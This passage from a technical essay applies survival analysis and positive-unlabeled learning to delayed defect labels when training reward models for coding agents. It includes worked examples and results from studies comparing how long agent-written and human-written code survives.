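| Waiting period | Share of defective changes wrongly called clean | Number of changes | Share of all clean labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 143 | 15% |
| 90 days | 37% | 74 | 8% |
| 180 days | 14% | 27 | 3% |

A longer wait also makes the training examples older. A project's code, developers and tasks change, and so do the features that predict a defect, a problem known as *concept drift*. Cabral and colleagues present a 90-day wait as a compromise between wrong labels and stale data. But they also cite advice from McIntosh and Kamei, who studied drift in two large projects, to train only on changes from the past 90 days. Under that advice, a change labeled clean after 90 days is already at the age limit.

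Old changes still have some value. When Cabral and colleagues trained a classifier only on a sliding window of recent changes, its average G-mean was 55%, compared with 61% for a similar classifier that kept learning from the whole history.

Coding agents add another source of drift because the agent changes too. With a 90-day wait, the newest clean examples come from the version in use three months ago, while Cursor can release a new version of Composer within hours. The reward model may then be trained on many mistakes that the current agent no longer makes. No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly this happens.

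### How many labels are wrong, and when it matters

*A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song and Minku, 2023) and *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures* (Song, Minku and Yao, 2023) measured the labeling errors that remain after different waiting periods in the same 13 GitHub projects. To approximate the true labels, both studies found the time by which 99% of a project's known defects had been discovered and discarded all changes younger than that. They then applied waiting periods of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days, ignoring defects discovered later. *Label noise* is the share of defective changes labeled clean.

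The studies differ in when the labeling happens. In *retrospective evaluation*, a researcher downloads a project's history and labels all of it at once. The waiting period is then only a minimum age, and most changes are much older. Song, Minku and Yao report these noise levels:

| | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 projects | 32% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| wp-Calypso | 66% | 63% | 42% | 20% |
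| JGroups | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In *continuous monitoring*, a team checks its classifier against each label as it arrives, so a change is exactly ω days old when it gets its clean label. Noise was higher here, at about 50% for a 15-day wait, and it tended to grow over a project's life because defects in later changes took longer to find. A waiting period chosen in the first year may therefore be too short by the fifth.

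#### Why the wait mattered only for monitoring

Both studies then checked how well a classifier's G-mean on the noisy labels estimated its G-mean on the true ones. In continuous monitoring, label noise changed the accuracy of this estimate by about 3% at most. Waiting longer reduced the noise but usually made the estimate less accurate. Waiting 90 days instead of 15 lowered its accuracy by a median of 3.73%, and by about 25% in VS Code.

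Longer waits can make the estimates worse because they measure the classifier's past performance. With a 90-day wait, the estimate reflects how well it handled changes from three months ago. Song and Minku confirmed this by repeating the comparison with true labels but the same delays, and longer waits still made the estimates worse. They suggest 15 days as a default for monitoring, although the best wait varied. It was 15 days in Broadleaf and 90 in Nova, where the features were steadier. Across the 13 projects, the time developers took to find defects did not predict which wait would work best.

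In retrospective evaluation, the waiting period had no significant effect (p = 0.564), and the estimates were close to the truth in every project even at 15 days. Fewer labels were wrong to begin with, and staleness mattered less because a longer wait only removes some changes from the end of a long history, whereas in monitoring it delays every estimate.

These results support short waits for testing a defect classifier, but not for training a reward model. Neither study measured how much worse a classifier becomes when it learns from wrong labels. Falessi and colleagues measured this for defective classes and found that the classifiers missed more defects.

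The findings on ranking also may not apply to comparing two versions of an agent. Song and Minku ranked four classifiers using a 15-day wait. The order was right in seven projects and had one pair reversed in each of the other six. All four classifiers were tested on the same changes, so the wrong labels affected them in similar ways. Two versions of an agent each produce their own changes, so wrong labels can affect one version more than the other.

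### Replacing the cutoff with a confidence

With only a waiting period, every clean label counts as equally reliable, even if the change closely resembles others that turned out to be defective. *A novel data stream learning approach to tackle one-sided label noise* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the wait but gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. The noise is "one-sided" because too short a wait makes only the clean labels unreliable.

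ODaSC sorts past changes into clusters with similar features and counts the clean and defective labels in each. When a change reaches the end of the wait without a flag, ODaSC compares it with the nearby clusters, giving more weight to the closest and most recently updated. The more known defects these clusters contain, the lower the confidence in the clean label. If no cluster is close enough, ODaSC uses the overall share of defective changes instead. Flagged changes, whose labels are not in doubt here, help calibrate the confidence scores.

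The confidence α determines how many times, on average, the classifier trains on the change:

Λ = λ · exp(α − δ)

Here λ compensates for the rarity of one class, and δ is a threshold that Song, Li and colleagues set to 0.8 or 0.9. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.8, a clean label with a confidence of 1 has a weight of about 1.22, and one with a confidence of 0.3 has half that weight, about 0.61.

Song, Li and colleagues tested ODaSC on 14 defect-prediction datasets with a 15-day wait. On every dataset except wp-Calypso, it had a higher G-mean than the same kind of classifier without confidences. The largest gain was on Tomcat, where G-mean rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

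The gain came from catching more defects, but false alarms also rose. On average across the datasets, the classifier caught 54% of defective changes, up from 45%, and correctly labeled 75% of clean changes, down from 81%. For 1,000 changes, 200 of them defective, that means nearly 20 more defects caught and nearly 50 more false alarms. A team that uses the classifier to choose changes for review may accept this. In a reward, each false alarm penalizes the agent for sound work, so the added false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more defects.

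The confidences were rough. Their root-mean-square error, which measures the typical gap between the confidence and the correct value of 0 or 1, ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, compared with 0.58 for random guesses. Random guessing is easy to beat, since even trusting every label completely would give an error of 0.39 if 15% of the labels were wrong. However, more accurate confidences might not help much, because a version of ODaSC that knew exactly which labels were wrong did not have a significantly better G-mean.

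Another limitation is that ODaSC treats a change as suspect only if it resembles defects that people have already found. If a new version of an agent starts making an unfamiliar kind of mistake, the clean labels on its changes will look trustworthy until someone flags the first few cases.

### When a fixed wait is good enough

A team can check a waiting period against its own history by taking changes that are several years old, finding those that were eventually flagged, and calculating what share of the flags arrived within ω days. If nearly all of them did, and the agent and the codebase change little in that time, a fixed wait gives usable labels and is simple to implement. By this test, 90 days was too short for all ten of the projects that Cabral and colleagues studied. They also caution that projects with infrequent changes may need longer. A fixed wait is best suited to heavily used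 services that deploy every merge, where faults are likely to appear soon.

The requirement is weaker if the team only wants to know which of two agent versions is better. A 30-day window can be enough if both versions get the same 30 days, work on similar tasks and make mistakes that surface equally fast. A version whose mistakes take longer to surface would look better than it is.

No practical wait is long enough for security defects, so the reward needs other evidence, such as having people inspect a sample of changes immediately. A fixed wait is also wasteful when the newest version matters most. Thirty days without a flag is some evidence that a change is sound, but with a 90-day wait the trainer ignores that evidence for another two months.

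## Estimating the rate of defects from incomplete follow-up

Survival analysis needs no waiting period, because each unflagged change counts only for the time it was observed. The trainer can use every record immediately, including those from the newest agent version, without labeling any unflagged change "clean".

These methods estimate how quickly people find and trace defects. Some defects are never found or traced, so if the flags are correct, the estimated share of changes that get flagged is a lower bound on the share that are defective.

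### The censored likelihood

Fitting a survival model means choosing the hazard that makes the observed records most probable. The probability of the records under a given hazard is the *likelihood*, which is a product with one factor for each change.

A change flagged at age t first went unflagged until t, which has probability S(t), and then received a flag, which happens at rate h(t). Its factor is h(t)S(t). For a change that is still unflagged at age t, only the first part is known, so its factor is S(t). If tᵢ is the time at risk of change i, and zᵢ is 1 for a flagged change and 0 for an unflagged one, the likelihood is

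L = ∏ᵢ h(tᵢ)^zᵢ · S(tᵢ)

Since S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du), its logarithm is

log L = Σᵢ [ zᵢ log h(tᵢ) − ∫₀^tᵢ h(u) du ]

The estimated hazard at a given age rises with the number of flags that arrived at that age and falls with the number of days at risk. In the simplest model, the hazard is a constant λ. With D flags and R days at risk in total, the log-likelihood is log L = D log λ − λR, which is largest at λ = D/R, the rate of flags per day at risk calculated earlier for the five sample records.

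A trainer who labels every unflagged change clean in effect replaces S(t), the probability that a change is still unflagged at age t, with the probability that it will never be flagged. For a ten-day-old change, the record supports only the much weaker claim that no one flagged it in its first ten days.

The likelihood also rests on the assumption that event time and censoring time are independent, which *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) makes in deriving it. When all records end on the same cut-off date, the censoring time depends only on the merge date. The assumption then fails if recent changes are better or worse than old ones, as they will be if the agent has changed. The trainer should therefore fit each agent version separately or include the version as a feature.

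### Ten changes worked by hand

Suppose one agent version has ten merged changes. Developers flagged three of them, 5, 20 and 60 days after merging. The other seven were still unflagged when observation ended, 10, 30, 30, 45, 90, 90 and 120 days after merging. Simple counting gives a flagged share of 30%, but four of the seven unflagged changes were observed for less than 60 days.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* allows for incomplete follow-up without assuming any shape for the hazard. At each age when a flag arrives, it takes the share of changes still at risk that were not flagged at that age. It then multiplies these shares.

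| Age (days) | Changes at risk | Flags | Share not flagged | Estimated survival past this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.59 |

The change censored at day 10 counts in the first row and then drops out. Only four changes remain at day 60, so the flag on that day lowers the estimated share of unflagged changes by a quarter. The estimated share flagged by day 60 is therefore 41%. Discarding the four changes with short follow-up would give too high a rate, 50%, because three of the remaining six were flagged.

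With only ten changes, the estimate of 0.59 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.20. The curve then stays flat until day 120, but that part is based on only three changes, and we can't tell from them whether the remaining changes are sound or just slow to fail. Models in which some changes never fail address that question directly.

The ten changes were at risk for 500 days in total and three were flagged, so a constant hazard would be 3/500, or 0.006 per day. That implies 30% of changes are flagged by day 60 and 51% by day 120, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 41% at both ages. The constant rate is too low early on because it averages over all 500 days, including the 120 days at risk after age 60, when no changes were flagged. Counting only the 380 days at risk up to age 60 gives 0.0079 per day and a flagged share of 38%. A common compromise is to use a different constant hazard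 for each age range.

The same method removes the newest agent's false advantage. Versions A and B from the earlier comparison have identical Kaplan-Meier curves up to day 30, when both are at 0.943. B's curve stops there, and we have no data on its later defects.

### Cox regression

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes a group, whereas a reward has to distinguish between individual changes. Cox regression relates the hazard to a change's features x:

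h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β·x)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape. Exponentiating a coefficient in β gives a hazard ratio. For example, if the coefficient for "edits no tests" is 0.7, changes that edit no tests are flagged at about twice the rate of otherwise similar changes that do, since exp(0.7) is about 2.

Fitting β does not require knowing h₀(t). Each time a flag arrives, the method compares the flagged change i with all the changes still at risk at the same age:

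exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ), where j runs over the changes still at risk

In the example, eight changes were at risk on day 20. Suppose three of them, including the flagged one, edit no tests, and let θ be the hazard ratio for such changes. The factor for this flag is θ/(3θ + 5), which is 0.125 if θ is 1 and 0.18 if θ is 2, so this flag is evidence for a higher ratio. The fitted θ maximizes the product of these factors over all flags.

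Every comparison is between changes of the same age, so a recent change doesn't appear safer just because it has had less time to be flagged. But the result is only a relative risk, so the trainer must also estimate the baseline hazard to predict the probability of a flag within 90 days.

#### Proportional hazards

Cox regression assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. The assumption would fail if a new version made fewer obvious mistakes but more obscure ones. Its hazard would be lower than the old version's in the first week and higher months later, and the single fitted ratio would depend on how long the trainer had followed the changes.

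The proportional hazards assumption has already failed for agent code. *Will It Survive?* compares how soon developers modified lines written by agents and by humans, counting changes made for any reason. The hazard ratio for agent lines relative to human lines was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. One remedy is to report a separate ratio for each period, as the study does. Another is to use the *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of days that a line stays unmodified within a fixed window, which does not require proportional hazards. Over 90 days, agent lines lasted an average of 0.8 days longer than human lines, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 days shorter to 3.8 days longer.

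#### Stratifying by repository

To allow for differences between projects, a *stratified* Cox model gives each repository r its own baseline hazard:

h_r(t | x) = h₀,r(t) · exp(β·x)

Stratifying by repository compares a change only with others in the same repository, so an agent's estimate doesn't improve just because it works in projects where code is rarely modified. This can change the result considerably. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Devin's hazard ratio for modification was 0.90 across all repositories, but 0.62 in a pooled model of the 31 repositories that had both Devin and human code. Stratifying the model of those 31 repositories raised the ratio to 1.06, although its interval included all three values.

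Stratification still assumes the same hazard ratio in every repository, which is also doubtful. In the project wandb/weave, developers modified 17% of the lines from human-supervised agents and 93% of the human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, they modified 73% of the agent lines and 1.3% of the human ones, though the agents had contributed only 30 lines. A stratified ratio averages over such differences. A repository that contains only one of two agents also adds no information to the comparison between them.

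### Hazards from a neural network

A reward model for code is usually a neural network that reads the change itself. The simplest way to train one on censored records is to divide time into intervals and predict a hazard for each. *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (2018) defines hⱼ as the probability of the event in interval j, given survival to the start of that interval. The probability of surviving the first k intervals is then

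S(k) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

Fitting the hazards is an ordinary classification problem. Each change contributes one example for every interval in which it was at risk, labeled "yes" if the flag arrived in that interval and "no" otherwise. An unflagged change contributes only "no" examples, and none for intervals after its observation ended.

The loss, as *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) writes it out, is the usual cross-entropy for binary classification:

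Loss = −Σⱼ Σᵢ [ yᵢⱼ log hᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − hᵢⱼ) ]

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if change i was flagged in interval j and 0 otherwise, and the inner sum covers only the changes at risk in that interval.

Observation often ends partway through an interval. The 2018 method counts a censored record as having survived the interval if it lasted at least half of it, and otherwise leaves it out of that interval. Dropping all such records would make survival look worse than it is. Applied to the ten changes, with 30-day intervals and day 30 counted in the second one, this gives:

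| Interval (days) | Changes counted | Flags | Hazard | Survival to end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 30–60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 60–90 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 90–120 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The ten changes become 19 training examples, three of which have the answer "yes". The final survival estimate is 0.58, close to the Kaplan-Meier value of 0.59. A network does the same calculation but lets each hazard depend on the change's code and features. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes the last step, in which a logistic function turns the network's output for each interval into a hazard h, and multiplying the values of 1 − h gives the survival curve.

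The network has a separate output for each interval, so it does not have to assume proportional hazards. It can learn that one kind of change tends to fail in the first week and another after several months. But the trainer has to choose the intervals. Wide intervals blur the timing, and narrowing them leaves fewer flags in each. If 10,000 changes yield 110 reverts, twelve intervals average about nine reverts each. *Survival stacking* (2021) avoids choosing intervals by creating a set of examples at each observed event, one for every subject still at risk. The ten changes give 10, 8 and 4 examples at the three flags, or 22 in all.

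A large network can also overfit this loss and bring back the original labeling error. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* shows that a sufficiently flexible network can bring the loss as close to its minimum as desired, but only by pushing the predicted hazards toward 1 where an event occurred and toward 0 everywhere else. On merged changes, the network would memorize that each unflagged change had no risk while under observation. Regularization and early stopping should help, and the trainer should compare predicted with observed flag rates on held-out changes.

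### When something else ends the record

Two kinds of model handle competing events such as the deletion of a module, and they answer different questions.

The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate of flags among changes that have had neither a flag nor a competing event. The trainer can fit it with any of the models above, treating deleted changes as censored at the time of deletion. This relies on the earlier assumption that deleted changes had the same risk as similar ones that stayed.

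The Fine–Gray model instead describes the *cumulative incidence*, the share of all changes flagged by a given age when deletions do happen. It keeps deleted changes in the risk set and assumes that features multiply the resulting "subdistribution" hazard by a constant factor.

Cause-specific and Fine–Gray analyses can give very different results. In an invented example, two agents write equally good code, which developers flag at a rate of 0.002 per day for as long as it exists. One agent works on a stable product where teams delete code at a rate of 0.001 per day. The other works on prototypes, where the deletion rate is 0.010 per day. After 180 days, developers have flagged 28% of the first agent's changes and 15% of the second's. The cause-specific hazard ratio is 1, but a Fine–Gray analysis makes the second agent look about half as risky. A reward based on the Fine–Gray analysis would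 therefore favor code that teams soon delete.

### What the models found for agent code

The most direct evidence on corrections comes from Xia and Miller, who followed lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded when and why a later commit first modified or removed each line. They stratified their Cox models by repository, adjusted for the role of the file, and allowed for correlation among lines from the same repository.

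| Event | Hazard ratio, agent against human lines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any modification or removal | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Agent lines were corrected at a rate about 50% higher than human lines, but overall modification rates did not clearly differ because agent lines had fewer changes of other kinds. In the Fine–Gray models, agent lines were about half as likely as human lines to be changed for style or formatting (a ratio of 0.48), and even less likely to be changed in merge, release or versioning work (0.28).

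The ratio for reverts is similar to that for bug fixes, but its interval is so wide that agent lines could be reverted anywhere from 43% less often than human lines to three and a half times as often. Reverts alone would therefore provide very little signal for learning a reward at this scale.

The absolute difference is also small. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Most of this gap opened soon after the merge, and the two shares then grew at about the same pace. The share of merged changes with at least one corrected line could be much higher than these shares of lines.

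Simple counting would have led to the opposite conclusion, because 75.8% of agent lines had survived unmodified by the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines tended to be younger, so they had less time to be modified. Differences between projects probably explain some of the gap too.

Individual projects differ widely from the average. Xia and Miller estimated a separate hazard ratio for overall modification in each of 177 projects, and differences between the projects accounted for almost all of the variation in these estimates. The ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. This association may not be causal, because projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

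#### Longer-lived code, but only by some measures

*Will It Survive?* followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, so each line had at least five months of follow-up. Agent-written lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83 for any modification (interval 0.75 to 0.93) when each pull request was weighted equally. The ratio rose to 0.91 and was not significant when each line was weighted equally instead.

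The ratio also varied by agent. It was 0.75 for Copilot, 0.69 for Codex and 0.96 for Devin. It was 1.81 for Cursor and 1.66 for Claude Code, but each had fewer than 50 pull requests, and neither differed significantly from human code.

Merge dates complicate the comparison. The median merge date was in mid-June for pull requests from the four supervised agents (all except Devin) and in early April for human ones, so the later part of the agents' follow-up covered a different period in each project's development. When the study compared only pull requests merged in the same month and repository, the ratio for these agents was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. This interval is too wide to confirm or rule out the difference.

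To check whether agent code lasted only because its defects surfaced slowly, the study compared the reasons agent and human code were modified. If it did, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to agent code. The shares were similar, at 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code. But the study used keyword rules to label the reasons, and a defect still hidden at the end of 2025 would have had no fix to count.

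#### The first three weeks

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, measured code survival at fixed times instead of fitting a survival model. They sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents and for humans, then checked whether the added lines were intact after three days, one week and three weeks. At each time, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have kept all their added lines. The differences were small: Cliff's delta, which ranges from −1 to 1, was between −0.05 and −0.14.

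Such short windows miss what happens later, and most of the advantage for agent code in *Will It Survive?* appeared after the third month. Popescu and colleagues also started counting edits from the first substantive commit of each pull request, so some of those edits may have been revisions during review.

How long code survives also depends on the project. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar three-week design to their data, 81.8% of Claude Code's lines were unmodified, compared with 91.7% of human lines and 96.1% of Copilot's. In comparisons within the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer.

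#### Predicting which code will change

A reward model also has to predict outcomes from what is known at the merge, and *Will It Survive?* gives reason for caution. It trained classifiers to predict whether a later commit would modify a file that an agent had changed. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen file that was later modified above one that was not, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used the words in the code reached 0.70, while a simple baseline that used only the file's size and its number of recent changes reached 0.78.

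Predicting when a file would be modified was harder. The study sorted the files that were later modified into four groups, from "within a day" to "more than a month". The best models scored 0.31 on macro F1, which averages accuracy over the four groups, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

These were ordinary classifiers that predicted any modification, and survival models of defects might do better. But the results suggest that if a file's history predicts its future better than the code does, a reward model may mistakenly give agents high rewards for editing files that rarely change. To reduce this risk, the trainer can include file history when estimating the hazard, then compare changes to equally active files when assigning credit.

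### Modifications and corrections rank agents differently

The choice of event can change which agent looks best. Besides the revert rates given earlier, Kraishan measured the churn of each agent's pull requests, which is the number of follow-up commits to a pull request's most-changed file divided by the number of lines the pull request changed.

| Agent | Churn compared with human pull requests | Odds of a revert compared with human pull requests |
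|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Much lower | 0.90 (not significant) |
| Copilot | Lower | 1.10 (not significant) |
| Cursor | Slightly lower | 1.00 |
| Codex | About the same | 0.50 |
| Devin | About the same | 1.31 |

A reward based on churn would rank Claude Code first and Codex and Devin equally, while one based on reverts would rank Codex first and Devin last. Claude Code's advantage in churn comes partly from dividing by the size of its pull requests, which are much larger than the others. But Codex does no better without that division, since the files in its pull requests received slightly more follow-up commits than those in human pull requests.

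Xia and Miller's results show the same problem when agents are compared with humans. A reward based on any modification would be almost the same for both, because the agents' code needed fewer formatting and release edits, which would offset most of the penalty for its extra bug fixes.

Some modifications are the agent continuing its own work. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Devin made half of its changes to its own merged code within 2.8 days. Of the 20 such commits they read, 14 either continued the original pull request's feature or fix or moved on to the next item in a series. Treating every modification as a failure would penalize an agent for splitting a large task into small merges.

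The event used for a reward should therefore be a revert or a traced fix, modeled through its cause-specific hazard. This approach depends on identifying the fixes correctly. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the choice of labels alone moved the ratio for corrections from below 1 to above 1.

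## Learning from known defects and unlabeled changes

Survival models estimate how soon someone will flag a change. A reward should also account for defects that nobody has found yet, so it should depend on the probability that a change is defective, flagged or not. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning estimates this probability, with "defective" as the positive class, so a higher probability means a lower reward.

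### From the flag rate to the defect rate

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start with an ordinary classifier trained to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones. For merged changes, its output estimates P(z = 1 | x), the probability that someone has flagged a change with features x. Only defective changes get flags, so

P(z = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(z = 1 | y = 1, x)

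Elkan and Noto assume that the last factor is the same for every positive example. It is then the label frequency, c, and dividing by it gives the probability of a defect:

P(y = 1 | x) = P(z = 1 | x) / c

In the running example at day 30, developers have flagged 5.67% of changes and c is 0.2835, which gives the correct defect rate of 0.0567 / 0.2835 = 0.20.

The same division works separately for each kind of change. Suppose half of the 1,000 changes edit complicated code and 32% of those are defective, while the other half are routine and 8% are defective. By day 30, developers have flagged 9.1% of the complicated changes and 2.3% of the routine ones. Dividing each flagged rate by 0.2835 recovers the defect rates of 32% and 8%.

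Dividing by a constant does not change the order, so a classifier that predicts flags perfectly would already rank changes correctly. But a reward usually needs the actual probabilities, for example to weigh the risk of a defect against the value of finishing a task.

Elkan and Noto also derive the probability that an unlabeled example is positive:

P(y = 1 | x, z = 0) = [(1 − c) / c] · P(z = 1 | x) / [1 − P(z = 1 | x)]

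The probability of a defect is 25% for an unflagged complicated change and 6% for an unflagged routine one. The trainer can enter each unflagged complicated change twice, as a defective example with weight 0.25 and as a sound one with weight 0.75. ODaSC also replaces a firm "clean" label with a degree of confidence, but it bases that confidence on nearby clusters, while these weights follow from the assumption about c.

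### A loss function that allows for hidden defects

A network can also learn the defect probability directly. Let π be the *class prior*, the true share of changes that are defective. With perfect labels, training would minimize the average loss, or risk:

Risk = π · D₁ + (1 − π) · S₀

Here D₁ is the average loss on defective changes, computed with the label "defective", and S₀ is the average loss on sound changes, computed with the label "sound". The trainer cannot compute S₀ because no change is known to be sound.

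However, the full set of changes is a mixture of defective and sound ones. If the trainer scores every change as though "sound" were the right answer, the average loss is

A₀ = π · D₀ + (1 − π) · S₀

where D₀ is the average of that loss over the defective changes. Solving for the unknown term and substituting it gives the *unbiased PU risk*:

Risk = π · D₁ + A₀ − π · D₀

This formula treats every change as sound and then subtracts the part of the loss that comes from defective changes. The trainer estimates D₁ and D₀ from the flagged changes, which works if they are a random sample of the defective ones. A₀ must cover all changes, including the flagged ones. Only 15% of the unflagged changes are defective, so averaging over the unflagged changes alone while keeping π at 20% would subtract too much.

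#### Why neural networks need a floor

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a flexible model can push this estimated risk below zero, although a real average loss cannot be negative. In the running example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a large network memorizes the records at day 30. It classifies the 57 flagged changes as defective and the other 943 as sound. Then D₁ is 0, D₀ is 1 and A₀ is 0.057, so the estimated risk is 0.057 − 0.20 = −0.143.

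A perfect classifier would identify all 200 defective changes and have an estimated risk of 0. The network that memorized the flags has a lower estimated risk, so training would select it even though it misses all 143 hidden defects. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as cross-entropy, the estimate can fall indefinitely.

The *non-negative PU risk* stops this by putting a floor under the part that estimates the loss on sound changes:

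Risk = π · D₁ + max(0, A₀ − π · D₀)

Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm checks this part on each small batch of training examples. If the part falls too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. The floor removes the advantage of memorizing, but the memorizing network still ties with the perfect classifier at zero. Which unflagged changes get high scores therefore still depends on which features are easiest for the network to use.

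Kiryo and colleagues tested both versions on four standard classification datasets, with 1,000 labeled positives in each. The unbiased version overfitted on all four. The non-negative version fixed the problem. It also beat ordinary training with a few hundred known negatives on three datasets and matched it on the fourth. But positives made up 40% to 50% of each dataset, and defects are usually much rarer.

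### Estimating the true share of defects

Both versions of the risk require the class prior π, and the Elkan–Noto correction requires the label frequency c. You can compute either from the other, since c is the flagged share divided by π.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labeled examples that it did not train on. In their simulation, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. The method assumes that a labeled example's features leave no doubt that it is positive. Kiryo and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic.

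This assumption is especially unrealistic for code, where a change can look like many defective ones and still be sound. In the example with complicated and routine changes, the classifier's average output over flagged changes is 0.077, far below the true label frequency of 0.2835. The estimated defect rate would be 0.0567 / 0.077, or about 74%, when the true rate is 20%. Elkan and Noto's alternative, which uses the classifier's highest output, still gives an estimate of 62.5% because even complicated changes are usually sound.

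An audit avoids this assumption. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues used one in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) to estimate how often X-ray reports omit a visible finding. They took the images whose reports did not mention a finding and counted how many showed it, according to a panel of radiologists.

For code, reviewers could inspect 200 randomly chosen unflagged changes at day 30. If they found defects in 30 of them, or 15%, the estimated class prior would be 0.057 + 0.943 × 0.15 = 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 25%. Reviewers will miss some defects, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

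#### What a wrong class prior does

If the class prior is wrong, every estimated defect probability is wrong by the same factor:

| Assumed share of defective changes | Estimate for complicated changes | Estimate for routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (only the flagged ones) | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 16% | 4% |
| 20% (correct) | 32% | 8% |
| 30% | 48% | 12% |

In the top row, PU learning gives the same answer as labeling every unflagged change clean, so a prior between the flagged share and the true share still improves on the naive labels. A prior that is too high penalizes sound work. With a prior of 30%, the gap between the two kinds of change is 36 percentage points instead of 24, which could teach an agent to avoid complicated code.

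Published results conflict on whether it is worse to set the prior too low or too high. When Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with priors up to 20% too low or too high, the low ones hurt performance more, and on one dataset the highest prior worked best. They suggest that a higher prior counteracts overfitting. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the prior controls a trade-off between missed findings and false ones, and they recommend erring on the low side. For a reward, a low prior also seems safer unless the network is clearly overfitting.

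### Results when positives are rare

In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) compared PU methods on 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of examples were positive. In one test, they kept the labels on a random 25% of the positives, close to the 28% of defects flagged by day 30 in the running example. Most of the methods below use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. PR-AUC summarizes precision across recall levels and is more informative than AUC when positives are rare.

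| Method | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unlabeled examples treated as negative | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| XGBoost, non-negative PU | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, PU loss focused on hard examples | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Random forest designed for PU data | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost, all labels known | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Five-layer neural network, non-negative PU | 0.54 | 0.12 |

PU learning recovered much of the performance lost to missing labels. In theory, naive labels should not have hurt the ranking here, because the labeled positives were a random sample. The gap probably arose because a flexible classifier trained on limited data partly memorizes which positives are labeled.

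The neural network did little better than guessing, even with the non-negative risk. The data were small tables of numbers, where tree-based methods tend to do well, so a pretrained model that reads code may do better. Still, keeping the risk non-negative does not guarantee a useful classifier, so it is worth comparing a neural reward model with a tree-based model that uses simple features such as file history.

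### Are defects flagged at random?

All of these corrections rely on a constant label frequency, an assumption that the PU literature calls "selected completely at random".

Age alone violates the assumption. Developers had flagged 28% of version B's defects by day 30 and 86% of version A's by day 180.

The remedy is to make the label frequency a function of age:

P(z = 1 | x, t) = c(t) · P(y = 1 | x)

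Here c(t) is the share of defects that people find and trace within t days, which is 1 − exp(−t/90) in the example. Dividing version B's flagged share by c(30) and version A's by c(180) gives 20% for both.

With this remedy, PU learning becomes a survival model. The probability that a change is still unflagged at age t is 1 − c(t) · P(y = 1 | x). For an average change, this is the survival function 0.8 + 0.2 exp(−t/90) from the running example. The trainer could estimate c(t) from old changes, or estimate it together with the probability of a defect, as delayed-feedback models do.

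The correction is unreliable for very new changes. For one-day-old changes, c(t) is only 0.011, so 1,000 of them would have about two flags. One more flag would raise the estimated defect rate by nine percentage points. By day 30, the estimate's standard error falls below three points.

#### When the chance of a flag depends on the code

The chance of a flag can also depend on the change itself. Zavitsanos and Paliouras derive the resulting error in the estimated risk:

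Bias = π · Cov( e(x)/c , ℓ(x, 1) − ℓ(x, 0) )

Here e(x) is the probability that a defective change with features x has a flag, and ℓ(x, 1) and ℓ(x, 0) are the losses when the correct label is "defective" and "sound". The covariance is taken over defective changes. If people tend to find the same defects that the classifier recognizes easily, the covariance is negative and the classifier looks better than it is. Choosing a different loss function does not remove the bias, because it comes from which defects get flags.

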